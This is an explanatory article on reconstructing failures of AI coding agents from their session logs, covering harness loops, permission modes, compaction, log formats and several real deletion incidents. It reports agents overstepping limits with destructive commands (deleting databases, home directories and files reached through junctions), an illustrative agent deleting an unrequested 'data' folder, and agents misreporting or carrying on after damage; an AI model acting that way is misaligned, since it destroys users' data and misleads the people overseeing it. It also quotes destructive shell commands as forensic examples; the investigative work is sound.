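# Using session logs to reconstruct failures of AI coding agents

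## What a coding agent does in a session

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. A developer types a request in plain language, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs shell commands until it is ready to report back. A session is one continuous run, from the first prompt to the last action. Some sessions end with lost data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the company Replit had deleted his production database during a code freeze, and within days another user reported that Google's Gemini CLI had destroyed his files. Vanlightly discusses both cases in *Remediation*, a blog post from the same month.

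Coding agents commonly store a session log, which records the messages, the commands the model requested, and the output that came back. Investigators normally start from this log when an agent fails. Reading it takes some knowledge of how an agent works, because many things that look odd in a log, such as a command that never ran or a "user" message that no user wrote, result from how the agent's parts pass text to each other.

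### Once round the loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. The program around it, called the harness, sends it text, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results. Nothing on the disk changes until the harness runs a tool. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are harnesses, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.3-Codex are models that run inside them. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, adds the operating system as a layer underneath, since that is where processes start.

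The loop that joins these layers is short. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) shows the full loop of Ark, a research prototype, in 18 lines of code. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, find the same core design in Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents, so one description applies to nearly all of them.

The harness begins by assembling the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the parts of this context in Codex as general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to, the user's standing instructions, the current working directory and finally the user's request. The general instructions form the system prompt, a fixed text that sets the agent's role and operating rules. In Codex,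 it is several hundred lines long. The standing instructions come largely from project instruction files, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, where a team writes rules for every session. A repository can hold several of these files, one for the whole project and others for single directories. According to UT Austin's slides, a stale rule in such a file misleads the agent in every later session.

The model then generates a response, which may contain plain text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. In Bolin's example, the model requests the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The harness checks whether it may run the command, asks a person for approval if its settings require that, and runs the command if allowed. The resulting output or error is called the tool result. The harness adds it to the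 context under the same ID as the call and queries the model again. When a response contains no tool call, the loop stops and the user gets the reply.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a short session in which the user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the file and its test file, edits the code, runs the tests again, and reports that all three pass. Anthropic counts this as four turns, one for each round trip to the model. OpenAI uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the final reply, so it would count the same session as one turn. Anyone comparing logs from two products has to choose one definition before counting turns.

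Labels can be similarly misleading, because an entry labeled as a user message may have come from a person or from the harness. Codex records its note about the working directory under the role "user", and Anthropic's development kit delivers tool results in messages of type "UserMessage".

A tool call is also only a request. If the person rejects it or the settings block it, the model receives a rejection message instead of the output and, according to Anthropic, typically tries another approach. The session log can therefore contain commands that never ran, such as one that would have erased a disk.

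### Permission and reach

The approval mode determines which actions the harness runs without asking. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the modes in Claude Code. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The acceptEdits mode allows file edits and some common filesystem commands inside the working directory, including `rm`, which deletes files. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the person's place. The bypassPermissions mode runs nearly everything. Codex has two separate settings, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The sandbox mode limits what a command can technically touch, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. By default, Codex can write only in the active workspace and has no network access. Bolin points out that the sandbox applies to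 Codex's own shell tool, while tools from outside servers that the user has connected must enforce their own limits.

It is unsafe to assume that whoever approved a command in a session log had read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after fifty or more earlier prompts. The exact figures deserve some caution because Anthropic ran the study to support its decision to stop asking people for approval, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. In newer sessions, a person may not have approved the command at all, because Anthropic made auto mode the starting mode on several of its plans in August 2026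 and extended this in later versions to interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

The damage an approved command can do depends on whose authority it runs under, which by default is the user's. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states that the agent can run any command its user could run from the same terminal. If a developer has logged in to a cloud provider there, the agent inherits those credentials, so a request to tidy up some code can end up affecting a production server. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) observes that the consequences of a tool call can extend past the tool to the operating system and beyond. Inherited credentials also limit what anyone can undo. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse those edits from inside the session, but it has no such copy of a remote database.

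An agent can also start subagents, which are separate instances that each take on part of the task. A subagent usually has a fresh context and returns only its final message to the agent that started it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the subagent. The main agent therefore continues with only a summary of the subagent's work, and an investigator who has only the main conversation sees the same summary. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code suppresses permission prompts for subagents that run in the background.

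### A picture made of text

The model keeps nothing between responses, so Codex resends the whole conversation with every request. Each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one because that saves computation. Until the session grows too long, an investigator can therefore treat the conversation before any given point, together with the system prompt and tool definitions, as what the model had to work from at that point.

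Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can process in one call. As the conversation nears that size, the harness performs compaction, replacing earlier material with a summary. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark study, put the trigger at about 80% of a 200,000-token window for the version of Claude Code it used and about 90% of a 272,000-token window for Codex. Larger windows have since delayed compaction, and Claude Fable 5 accepts a million tokens, but long sessions still trigger it, some of them repeatedly. Each new summary then builds on the previous one, so a detail left out of one summary stays lost unless the agent happens to come across it again.

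Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way, and it advises users to put lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, which the harness resends with every request. A rule that a user typed in the first message, such as "leave the live database alone", has no such protection. To measure how bad the loss can be, Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into a context, had Anthropic's compaction service shorten it, and then asked whether given items had been in the set. They had told the service in advance that these would be the only questions. The answers were close to random guesses, and a control experiment traced the errors to the compaction. The result is a reason to be wary of relying on summaries for specific details, but the error rate should not be applied to ordinary sessions, because 15,000 arbitrary items are much harder to summarise than a conversation about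 code.

The full history is usually still kept in storage. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), another comparison of agents' source code, describes a design that inserts a marker where it condenses the conversation but leaves the original stream of events untouched, so that someone can replay the session later. The log therefore contains more than the model had in its context, and a user's rule that appears at the start of the log may no longer have been in the context when the agent broke it.

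Compaction is only one way the context can stop matching the state of the machine. The agent sees the computer only through text that the harness puts in its context, and that text describes the machine as it was when some command ran. Suppose an agent reads a settings file and finds the address of a test database. An hour later, a developer working in another window changes the file to point to the live database. The agent then runs the project's reset script, which empties the live database. The tool result shows success and no error, because the script worked as designed. Claude Code adds a note to the context when a file it read earlier changes on disk, which would help in this case, but not if the change had been made on a remote server.

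Output can also be lost before it reaches the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a software agent that leaves a bug in place because the code around the model does not pass on all the error messages from the terminal. Vanlightly uses the term "mental model drift" for the general condition, in which the agent has a wrong picture of the system it is working on. The Gemini CLI failure began this way, when the agent proceeded as though a failed command had worked. Drift also makes the damage harder for the agent to repair, because it plans the repair from the same wrong picture.

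### What an investigator wants to know

Someone investigating a failed session wants to know what the agent did and in what order, which step caused the failure, and why the agent took that step.

Session logs show fairly well what happened and in what order, such as whether a process started or which of two files disappeared first. An investigator can check these facts against records that have nothing to do with AI. OpenAI (2026), describing how its own security team supervises Codex, notes that traditional security logs already record much of this, including processes, file changes and network connections. According to OpenAI, those logs mostly don't show why the agent acted or what the user intended, so it looks for that in the agent's own logs, which include the original request and the approval decisions.

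A session log alone can't establish which step caused a failure. Saying that a step caused it means claiming that the database would have survived if that step had gone differently, and the log records only what happened. The log can narrow the candidates, sometimes to one, but the claim still needs an argument or an experiment to support it.

Logs are least useful for explaining why the agent took the step. If the user asked for the deletion, the log will probably include the request. If nobody asked, the investigator has to find out what in the model or its surroundings produced the command. Ezell and colleagues argue that such causes form a chain. The cause closest to the harm is an error of understanding or decision. Conditions of the particular job, such as an ambiguous request or a tool with excessive access, come before that error, and choices in the design and training of the system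 are further back. To test explanations along the whole chain, they call for activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it and information about its tools. Even with all of these, the cause may remain unclear. OpenAI had full access to its GPT-4o model, but when an update in April 2025 made the model excessively flattering, the cause was not obvious to the company.

Logging, auditing and live monitoring involve the same records, and people often confuse them. Logging means making the records, auditing means examining them afterwards, and live monitoring means watching a session as it runs in order to intervene. Claude Code's auto mode is an example of live monitoring, since its classifier can block a command before it runs. In the study with paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The other 11% would have run, and working out what such a command did requires auditing.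 *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), an early paper on the subject, says auditing can also inform monitoring, because analysis of old logs may reveal unfamiliar behaviour that a monitor should look for in future.

Reconstructing a failure requires auditing logs, which have to be recorded beforehand, often well before anyone sees a use for them. Codex can export a structured record of prompts, approval decisions and tool results to a company's own log store, but the export is off by default. Even when it is turned on, it redacts the text of users' prompts by default.

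## What the session log records

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) each write a log to the user's disk, even when nobody has turned on an export. All three use JSONL, a text format in which each line is a separate record with named fields. Cursor also keeps some data in a local database.

Most of what people know about Claude Code's log format comes from outside developers studying their own files. According to the *Claude Code Glossary* from Apache SkyWalking, an open-source monitoring project, Anthropic publishes no schema for the records, and the format changed while the project was working on it. The project's *Claude Code Adapter* is the most detailed account and covers versions up to 2.1.286, with measurements from October 2026. Most of its counts come from one developer's machine, with about 3,000 files and 1.1 GB of logs. They show what can turn up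 in a log, but the percentages may differ elsewhere.

### The fields of one record

The record below is invented and shortened, but it follows Claude Code's format. It shows the model requesting a deletion after a developer asked the agent to delete old build output.

```json
{
  "type": "assistant",
  "uuid": "rec-6",
  "parentUuid": "rec-5",
  "sessionId": "session-1",
  "timestamp": "2026-09-14T14:02:31.402Z",
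  "cwd": "/home/dev/shop",
  "version": "2.1.270",
  "message": {
    "id": "msg_003",
    "model": "claude-opus-5",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "tool_use",
        "id": "toolu_003",
        "name": "Bash",
        "input": { "command": "rm -rf build data" }
      }
    ],
    "usage": { "input_tokens": 412, "output_tokens": 58 }
  }
}
```

The `uuid` identifies this record, and `parentUuid` identifies the one before it. The `cwd` field holds the working directory, which determines what `build` and `data` refer to in the command. The working directory can change during a session (Apache SkyWalking found 52 in one log), so an investigator has to read it from the same record as the command. The `version` field gives the harness version. The `message` field contains the model's name, the token counts and the tool call, which includes its own ID and the full text of the command.

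The spelling of a field name suggests whether the field was part of the exchange with the model. *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line*, a developer's guide to the format, notes that names with underscores, such as `tool_use`, generally belong to the content that passes between the harness and the model, while names in camel case, such as `parentUuid`, belong to the harness's bookkeeping, which the model never receives.

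The session log can hold more of a tool result than the model received. The harness stores each result in a record of type `user`, with the ID of the call, and often adds a field called `toolUseResult`. For a shell command, that field stores normal output and error output separately and records any interruption. Apache SkyWalking examined 516 results whose output was long enough to spill into a separate file. Where the harness had cut the text for the model, the model's version was about 28 KB shorter than the copy in `toolUseResult`. An error message in the missing part would be in the log even though the model had not received it with that result.

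### A deletion in eight records

Here is the whole invented session, with short numbers in place of the long IDs. The "Follows" column corresponds to `parentUuid`.

| Record | Time | Type | Follows | Call ID | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05 | user | none | none | Prompt asking the agent to delete the old build output because the disk is nearly full |
| 2 | 14:02:09 | assistant | 1 | T1 | Request to run `ls` |
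| 3 | 14:02:09 | user | 2 | T1 | Result listing `build`, `data` and `src` |
| 4 | 14:02:14 | assistant | 3 | T2 | Request to run `npm run clean` |
| 5 | 14:02:16 | user | 4 | T2 | Result marked as an error: the project has no "clean" script |
| 6 | 14:02:31 | assistant | 5 | T3 | Request to run `rm -rf build data` |
| 7 | 14:03:58 | user | 6 | T3 | Empty result with no error mark |
| 8 | 14:04:03 | assistant | 7 | none | Report that the old build output is gone and 3.1 GB is free again |

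Record 1 contains the user's request, which did not include `data`. Record 3 shows that a directory named `data` existed and that its name was in the model's context before the deletion. The model had no information from this session about the directory's contents, because it had not run any command to inspect them.

Records 4 and 5 show that the agent first tried the project's own cleanup script, which did not exist, and then wrote a deletion command itself. The log establishes that order, but it is an inference that the error prompted the agent to improvise. Record 6 rules out one innocent explanation, that `rm` deleted more than the model had requested, because the request names `data` explicitly.

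Record 7 doesn't confirm that `data` is gone, so the investigator has to check the disk. Apache SkyWalking found that about 14% of tool results have no error field, and it warns against reading a missing field as success. `rm -rf` also prints nothing both when it works and when the named directories don't exist.

Record 8 is the model's account of its work, and it leaves out `data`. The figure of 3.1 GB has no source in the log, because no command measured free space. Someone who read only Record 8 would conclude that the agent had done exactly what the user wanted.

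The log also doesn't show why 87 seconds passed between records 6 and 7. The deletion may have been slow, or a person may have spent most of that time looking at an approval prompt. *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line*, which describes version 2.1.150, lists a duration for shell commands, but Apache SkyWalking found none in versions from 2.1.220 onward.

None of the eight records shows who approved the deletion. Claude Code writes a `permission-mode` record when the approval mode changes, and if the latest one had set `acceptEdits`, the command could have run without a prompt. The log also has no copy of what was in `data`. Claude Code saves copies of files before edits in `file-history-snapshot` records, but according to the same guide, these cover only files changed with its editing tools.

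### Complications in real files

Real logs rarely form a chain as simple as these eight records. Claude Code splits a single model response over several records, about two on average in Apache SkyWalking's files, and only the shared `message.id` shows that they belong together. The chain also forks when the model requests two commands at once, so an investigator who follows `parentUuid` backward from a late record will miss one of the branches. Apache SkyWalking tried this method on 86,687 model responses, and in 39% of cases the reconstructed conversation contained a tool call without its result. Reading the file from top to bottom and matching calls to results by ID avoided the problem in all but one of 2,623 files.

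The order of lines is more reliable than the timestamps, which were out of order for nearly 3% of records. Some records appear twice because Claude Code may write a batch of earlier records again, with the same IDs and times, just before compaction. In 314 of the 1,533 repeated records, the second copy was missing the command's output. A program that keeps the second copy would wrongly show that these commands printed nothing, so it is better to keep the first.

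Compaction adds a `compact_boundary` record to the log. *claude code session continuation* (2026) shows one from a compaction that the harness started automatically at 167,219 tokens. The record has no `parentUuid`, which breaks the chain, but its `logicalParentUuid` points to the last message before the boundary.

A message that the user types while the agent is busy may be stored as an attachment instead of a `user` record, so filtering out the `user` records that came from the harness may not leave everything the user typed. In one of Apache SkyWalking's measurements, a third of all human messages existed only as attachments. If the developer in the example had typed "leave data alone" while the agent was listing files, a program that read only `user` records could have missed it.

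Each subagent has its own file, in a folder belonging to the main session. The file contains the main session's ID, and the subagent's ID is in the file name. These files preserve the intermediate steps that never reach the main agent, but they are easy to miss. Most subagents in Apache SkyWalking's collection came from workflows, which are scripted runs of many agents, and Claude Code stores those files in deeper subfolders. A search of the top folder alone found 107 of the 2,910 subagent files. Subagent files also record less detail. When the main agent edits a file, the log includes a patch showing the changed lines, but none of the 453 subagent edits that Apache SkyWalking checked had one.

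The main log repeats a response's full token count on the record for each piece of that response, so adding up all the records gave more than twice the true total.

One piece of work can extend over several sessions, because the `/clear` command starts a new file with no link to the old one. Resuming a session adds to the existing file, so one session can extend over several weeks. One log continued after a gap of 659 hours.

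### Codex and Cursor

Codex keeps its logs under `~/.codex/sessions/`, in folders for the year, month and day, according to *pond-db 0.8.0*, a program that reads them. *toolpath-codex 0.5.0*, another such program, describes each line as having three outer fields: a timestamp, a type and a payload. The outer layer doesn't identify the previous record, so a reader has to infer it from the order of the lines.

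A Codex log contains a record called `session_meta` that describes the session's starting conditions. *codex session file schema* shows an example from December 2025 that contains the working directory, the Codex version, the text of the project's AGENTS.md file, the model provider, and the Git branch and commit. An investigator can use the commit, a saved state of the code, to retrieve the code as it stood at the start of the session, except for any uncommitted changes.

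Tool results are easier to find in Codex logs than in Claude Code logs. *Codex (OpenAI) Session Files Structure* lists `function_call` for a tool call and `function_call_output` for its result, so results are not mixed in with the user's messages. All four descriptions come from outside developers, and the `session_meta` example is from version 0.63.0, so anyone using them on a newer log should check its version number first.

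There is less public information about Cursor's format. In *Agent chat missing from sidebar*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user describes a session with about 4,700 messages that disappeared from the sidebar. The transcript was still on disk, in a folder called `agent-transcripts`. Cursor's local database had a separate entry for the session, which listed its status as "aborted" and marked it as archived. The user restored the session to the sidebar by changing those values. An investigator should look in both places and treat the status in the database with caution, since a user can edit it. The user doesn't say whether Cursor records approvals or the exact model version.

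An application's session list may not show every session that exists. Anthropic's *Manage sessions* explains that Claude Code's desktop app, website and VS Code extension each keep their own list. In *45 MB of Claude Code Sessions You Don't See*, Arthur says the desktop app stores sessions in a different place from the terminal version.

### What an exported record contains

Claude Code and Codex can also send records to a company's own server using OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring data. This export is off by default in both tools.

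Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes three kinds of data. Metrics are running totals, such as tokens used. Events describe single occurrences, such as a tool finishing. A trace covers everything that one user prompt set off, recorded as nested, timed operations called spans. The span for a prompt contains a span for each model request and each tool call. A tool call's span contains one span for the wait for permission and another for the execution. In the invented session, these two spans would show how much of the 87 seconds was waiting and how much was deletion. Tracing is still in beta and is turned on by a separate setting.

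The export is also better than the local file at showing who approved a command. Each decision event gives a source. In an interactive terminal session, `user_temporary` normally means a person chose "Yes" for that action, and `hook` means a script the user had installed decided. `config` usually means Claude Code decided without asking, because of a saved rule, the approval mode or permission granted earlier in the session, but the event does not show which. Claude Code also reports `config` when the attempt to ask for permission fails.

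By default, Anthropic redacts the text of prompts and responses from the export and omits the arguments of tool calls. The export would show the deletion in record 6 as a shell command, with its duration and whether it succeeded, but without the text `rm -rf build data`. Operators can turn on prompts, tool details and tool output separately, but even then Claude Code cuts output at 60 KB by default. For these reasons, Apache SkyWalking builds its reconstructions from the local files and uses the export for extra measurements.

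Another switch saves each complete request that Claude Code sends to the model and each complete response. These requests are the best evidence of what the model was given. A transcript can't fully replace them, because the harness adds material when it assembles a request and arranges it differently in different versions. For example, Claude Code puts a block containing the standing instructions, the user's email address and the date before the first message. Apache SkyWalking could recover 89% to 99% of that block's data from the logs, but not its exact wording and order. The reasoning text is removed even from the complete requests.

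Until version 2.1.259, the system prompt was available only in these saved requests. It now also appears in local logs, at least those from the VS Code extension, where Apache SkyWalking found it in 42 of 44 sessions. Sampling settings, such as the temperature that controls how random the model's choices are, are still missing. Apache SkyWalking's list of fields in a saved request includes an output length limit and a reasoning setting, but no temperature.

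An investigator who has both the local file and the export can join them by tool-call ID, which appears in both. Anthropic also suggests matching model responses by request ID, but Apache SkyWalking found that this ID is sometimes missing from real responses and sometimes present on messages the harness wrote. Line order works best for sorting the local file. For the export, Anthropic recommends sorting by timestamp, because the event counter restarts whenever Claude Code does.

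### Shared names and formats

A company that uses several agents would want their logs to use the same name for the same fact. OpenTelemetry defines shared names for generative AI, all beginning with `gen_ai`. Claude Code uses them for the provider, the requested model, the response ID, the reason a response ended and the tool-call ID. It logs token counts, durations and approval decisions under its own names. A monitoring program that recognized only the shared names could therefore identify the deletion's tool call, but not whether a person had approved it.

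Hugging Face's *Session Traces Format* is one attempt at a common format for whole sessions. It is simple and meant for display, with a line describing the session followed by a line for each message. Hugging Face's viewer already reads logs from Claude Code, Codex and another agent called Pi, and developers of other harnesses can write their logs in this format to have them displayed the same way.

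Apache SkyWalking released a more ambitious version in September 2026 with *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes*. Its *Unified Conversation Model* sets out a structure meant to work for any agent, and its *Session Data* describes adapters for Claude Code, Kiro and LangChain. The most useful feature for an investigator is a label on each link that shows how well the evidence supports it. A tool result matched by ID counts as exact, while the link between a workflow and its subagents counts as an inference, because the workflow's journal doesn't identify the call that started the workflow.

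Neither format has replaced the agents' own logs, so both projects rely on converting those logs, which loses information. Apache SkyWalking's converted messages leave out the working directory, the Git branch and the harness version. Record 6 would still contain `rm -rf build data` after conversion, but it would not show which project's `data` that was. Investigators should therefore keep the original file.

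Tracing a piece of code back to a session is only partly possible. When an agent runs `git commit`, Claude Code's export can include the new commit's identifier if the operator has turned on tool details.

### What to expect in a log

The table describes Claude Code unless it names another product.

| Item | Recorded? | Where to find it, and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts and model replies | Normally | Local log; redacted in exports by default |
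| Tool calls with arguments | Normally | Local log; arguments omitted from exports by default |
| Tool results | Normally | Local log, sometimes in a longer version than the model received |
| Timestamps and call IDs | Normally | Local log and exports |
| Working directory and harness version | Normally | Message records in Claude Code; `session_meta` in Codex |
| Model name and token counts | Normally | Model responses in the local log; also in exports |
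| Subagent transcripts | Normally | Separate files, without patches for edits |
| Source of an approval | Sometimes | Exports; the local log has changes of approval mode |
| Full system prompt | Sometimes | Saved requests; local logs of the VS Code extension since 2.1.259 |
| Time a shell command took to run | Sometimes | Exports |
| Earlier contents of changed files | Sometimes | Local log, for changes made with the editing tools |
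| Git commit at the start | Sometimes | `session_meta` in Codex |
| Reasoning text | Sometimes | Usually empty in local logs and always redacted in exports |
| Sampling settings such as temperature | Normally absent | Not among the listed fields of saved requests |
| Effects of child processes | Normally absent | The log has the command and its output; a separate plugin or a system trace can record changes |
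| Edits by the user outside the agent | Normally absent | At most a note that a file the agent had read has changed |

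## What a logged command did to the machine

A session log stores the command that the model requested. The harness, the shell, the programs it starts and the file system all affect what that command does to the disk, so the same logged command can have different results.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues, in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports from 2024 to 2026 of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have. Shell commands accounted for 65% of the damage. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot track only changes made with their own editing tools, not those made by shell commands. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for a record of those changes. In the 152 reports that gave the agent's reaction, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and another 11% made false statements about what had happened. These percentages describe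 failures that people chose to report, so they don't apply to ordinary sessions.

### From text to effect

Suppose a model tries to empty a build folder by requesting `rm -rf "$OUT"/*`. The variable `OUT` is supposed to hold the folder's path, `/home/dev/shop/build`.

The raw log stores this command as `rm -rf \"$OUT\"/*` because JSON puts a backslash before each quotation mark inside a string. The harness removes those backslashes before running the command. An investigator has to remove them too, because a backslash before a quotation mark also has a meaning in some shells, and a command copied from the raw file can look different from the one that ran.

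The harness determines the shell, working directory and environment variables for a command. Some harnesses start a new shell for every command, so a variable that one command sets may be gone by the next.

Before `rm` starts, the shell replaces `$OUT` in `rm -rf $OUT/*` with the variable's value, replaces `*` with the names of matching files, and splits the result into separate arguments. In Bash, single quotes prevent all replacement, while double quotes still allow variables to be replaced. `rm` receives only the finished list of names. If `OUT` is empty, the line becomes `rm -rf /*`, and `rm` receives the name of every folder at the top of the file system. The log contains the original line whether or not `OUT` is empty.

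A command may also start other programs. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent runs `make` to build a project, and a script several calls down leaks the user's private key and then corrupts it. The log would contain `make` and whatever the build printed.

The file system determines what each name refers to. A folder may be a link to another folder or a mount point for a different disk. Permissions control which deletions succeed.

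### A home directory at the end of the line

In December 2025 a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository and lost the contents of a Mac's home directory. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* gives the user's handle as u/LovesWorkin. The fullest first-hand account is the user's post, which survives as a copy titled *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*. It includes Claude's reading of the log afterwards, which Willison (2025) also quoted. According to that reading, the agent had run this command:

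```bash
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three names refer to folders inside the working directory. The shell replaces an unquoted `~` at the start of a word with the path of the user's home directory, so the fourth argument pointed outside the repository. A person who knows this rule can see the damage from the logged command alone, which makes this the easiest of the four cases to reconstruct.

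The post doesn't explain why the model added `~/`. It may have been a mistake in generating the list. Alternatively, the repository may have contained a folder literally named `~`, which a badly quoted path can create, and the command may have been meant to delete that folder. An earlier directory listing in the log would show whether the folder existed. Using `./~/` would have deleted it safely, because the shell doesn't expand that path to the home directory.

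Claude also listed what the command would have erased, including the desktop, the documents folder and the stored passwords. It predicted these losses from the command's text. `rm` may have failed on some files or stopped partway through, so an investigator has to check the disk or a backup to find out what was actually lost.

### A variable that was empty too soon

The Mythic Society in Bengaluru documents ancient inscriptions, temples and coins. On 19 July 2026 the director of its digital conservation project, Udaya Kumar P L, was using Claude Code with the model Fable 5 to clear an application's cache. The agent's command instead deleted much of what was on the machine. The details below come from The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a blog post that draws on Udaya's report on GitHub.

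The agent used `find` to locate folders with "ache" in their names and run a small script on each one. The script was meant to receive the folder's path as its first argument, `$1`. The model put the script in double quotes, so the outer shell, where `$1` had no value, replaced it with an empty string before the script started.

```text
As the model wrote it:     sh -c "rm -rf \"$1\"/* 2>/dev/null" _ {}
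The script that sh got:    rm -rf ""/* 2>/dev/null
What rm then received:     -rf /bin /boot /etc /home /mnt /usr ...
```

Single quotes around the script would have prevented this. `rm`'s protection against deleting the root folder didn't help, because it checks for `/` itself, and `rm` had received a list of the folders inside it.

The CyberSec Guru's account is second-hand, but anyone can safely test this part of it by replacing `rm -rf` with `echo`, which prints the names that `rm` would have received. This shows how the command expands, but not which files it deleted.

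The agent was working in WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows and makes the Windows drives available under `/mnt`, so the deletion reached the C: and D: drives. The CyberSec Guru attributes this partly to elevated privileges, which is doubtful because the command contained `sudo -u www-data`, which switches to the web server's account, and that account normally has few rights. A likelier explanation is that WSL2 by default gives every Linux account the same access to Windows files as the Windows user. That doesn't explain the reported loss of live databases on the Linux side, because the web server's account normally can't delete a database server's files. An investigator would need to know who owned those files.

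The log of such a command probably shows little about its effect. The `2>/dev/null` at the end discards error messages, so thousands of refused deletions would leave no trace in the tool result. According to The CyberSec Guru, the agent noticed files disappearing and tried to kill the process and shut down WSL2, but Claude Code's safety classifier blocked it twice. Udaya shut the system down by hand after about four minutes. A timeline built from the log should not treat the agent's blocked commands as the end of the deletion.

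The society lost about 15% of its archive. Recovery software could still list file names, but the solid-state drive had already cleared the blocks that held the contents.

### A folder name passed through two Windows shells

The third case has a logged command, a large loss and no confirmed link between them. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a Codex user describes an agent that tried to delete a small test folder named `qa,comma`. The post gives the command as follows:

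```text
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""
```

Codex passed this to PowerShell, which started the older Windows shell `cmd` to run its built-in `rmdir` command. The command timed out after about 14 seconds. The workspace folder still existed, but almost everything in it was gone.

The user suspects that the folder name got lost between PowerShell and `cmd`, leaving `rmdir` to delete the current directory. The empty workspace fits this explanation, because Windows won't remove a directory that a running process is using as its working directory, but it will remove the contents. Fourteen seconds is also a long time for deleting one small folder. However, `rmdir` has no default target and normally stops with a syntax error when it receives no folder name. For the user's explanation to hold, the name must have turned into another valid path, such as `.` for the current directory.

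The quoting makes that kind of change plausible. PowerShell escapes a quotation mark inside a string with a backtick, not a backslash, so a string that contains `\"` can end too early. PowerShell also treats a comma outside quotation marks as a list separator. A stray backslash would be especially dangerous, because a lone `\` means the root of the current drive in Windows. The post mentions losses only in the workspace, which fits `.` better than `\`, although the timeout may have cut a larger deletion short.

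It is also unclear whether the backslashes were part of the command or came from the log's JSON encoding. If they came from the encoding, PowerShell received a different line. Windows can record the full command line of each new process if an administrator has turned that on. The record for `cmd` would show what PowerShell passed to it, but `rmdir` would have no record of its own because it runs inside `cmd`. Without such a record, the next best evidence would come from repeating the command on a disposable machine with the same versions of Codex and PowerShell.

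Someone replied on the forum that other users had reported similar problems and promised to escalate the matter. The thread doesn't include a finding.

### Folders that led somewhere else

A delete command can remove the wrong files even when the shell passes on exactly the path the model intended. This can happen with a Windows junction, a folder entry that points to another folder. Programs can open files through the junction as if they were stored there. Some deletion tools remove only the junction, while others follow it and delete the files in the folder it points to.

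TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, published on 25 September 2026, reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of a developer's live files in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* adds that the developer had asked the agent to repair software for analysing stock-options data, and had told it to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 junctions, many or all of which pointed back to the live files. When the agent cleared out the old environment, the deletion went through the junctions to the live files.

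The command deleted about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The difference roughly matches the reported 48,218. The deletion also destroyed Git's stored copies of the files, so Git could not restore their contents. It could still list thousands of file names because its index survived.

The original Reddit post is gone, and TechRadar's articles don't include the command, so it isn't possible to check which tool followed the junctions. An investigator with the full log would want the exact command, the program that carried it out and that program's version. They would also need evidence that the junctions had existed, but the deletion probably removed the junctions too. An earlier directory listing could help, because the `dir` command in `cmd` marks junctions as `<JUNCTION>`. The script that built the test environment could also contain evidence of them.

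The agent told the developer immediately that it had broken something. A quick admission like this helps investigators find the right point in the log, but they still need to check the agent's explanation against the disk.

### Effects that no tool call explains

An investigator can also start from the damage and find no logged command that would have caused it. One developer found that a commit at 03:33 had recorded the deletion of about 876 files. The session that produced it was about adding a feature to an audio transcription tool. Nobody had mentioned deleting files, and the agent had not run `git rm`.

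The developer had installed hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at certain points. One hook ran `git add` whenever Claude Code edited a file, and another committed the staged changes when a session ended. Both relied on Git's index, the list of files that will make up the next commit. Ten sessions were using the same repository and index that night. At some point the index went missing, so the next `git add` created a new one with only one file. When the second hook made its commit, Git compared that one file with the hundreds in the previous commit and recorded the rest as deleted. A language model then wrote a commit message that described the change as routine tidying.

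The files had never left the disk, and the developer restored Git's record from the previous commit. With Claude's help, the developer reconstructed this sequence from the session logs and the Git history. The hooks explain well how one missing index became a mass deletion. The index may have gone missing because sessions collided, but this is inferred from the fact that ten of them were running. To find the hooks' role, an investigator has to read the hook scripts as well as the tool calls.

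An effect with no log entry may also be unrelated to the agent. *Claude Code runs Git reset –hard origin/main against project repo* (mthwsjc_, 2026), posted on 29 March, drew attention to a GitHub issue that blamed Claude Code for erasing uncommitted work every ten minutes. The command in the title discards local changes to tracked files, making the files match the version on the remote server.

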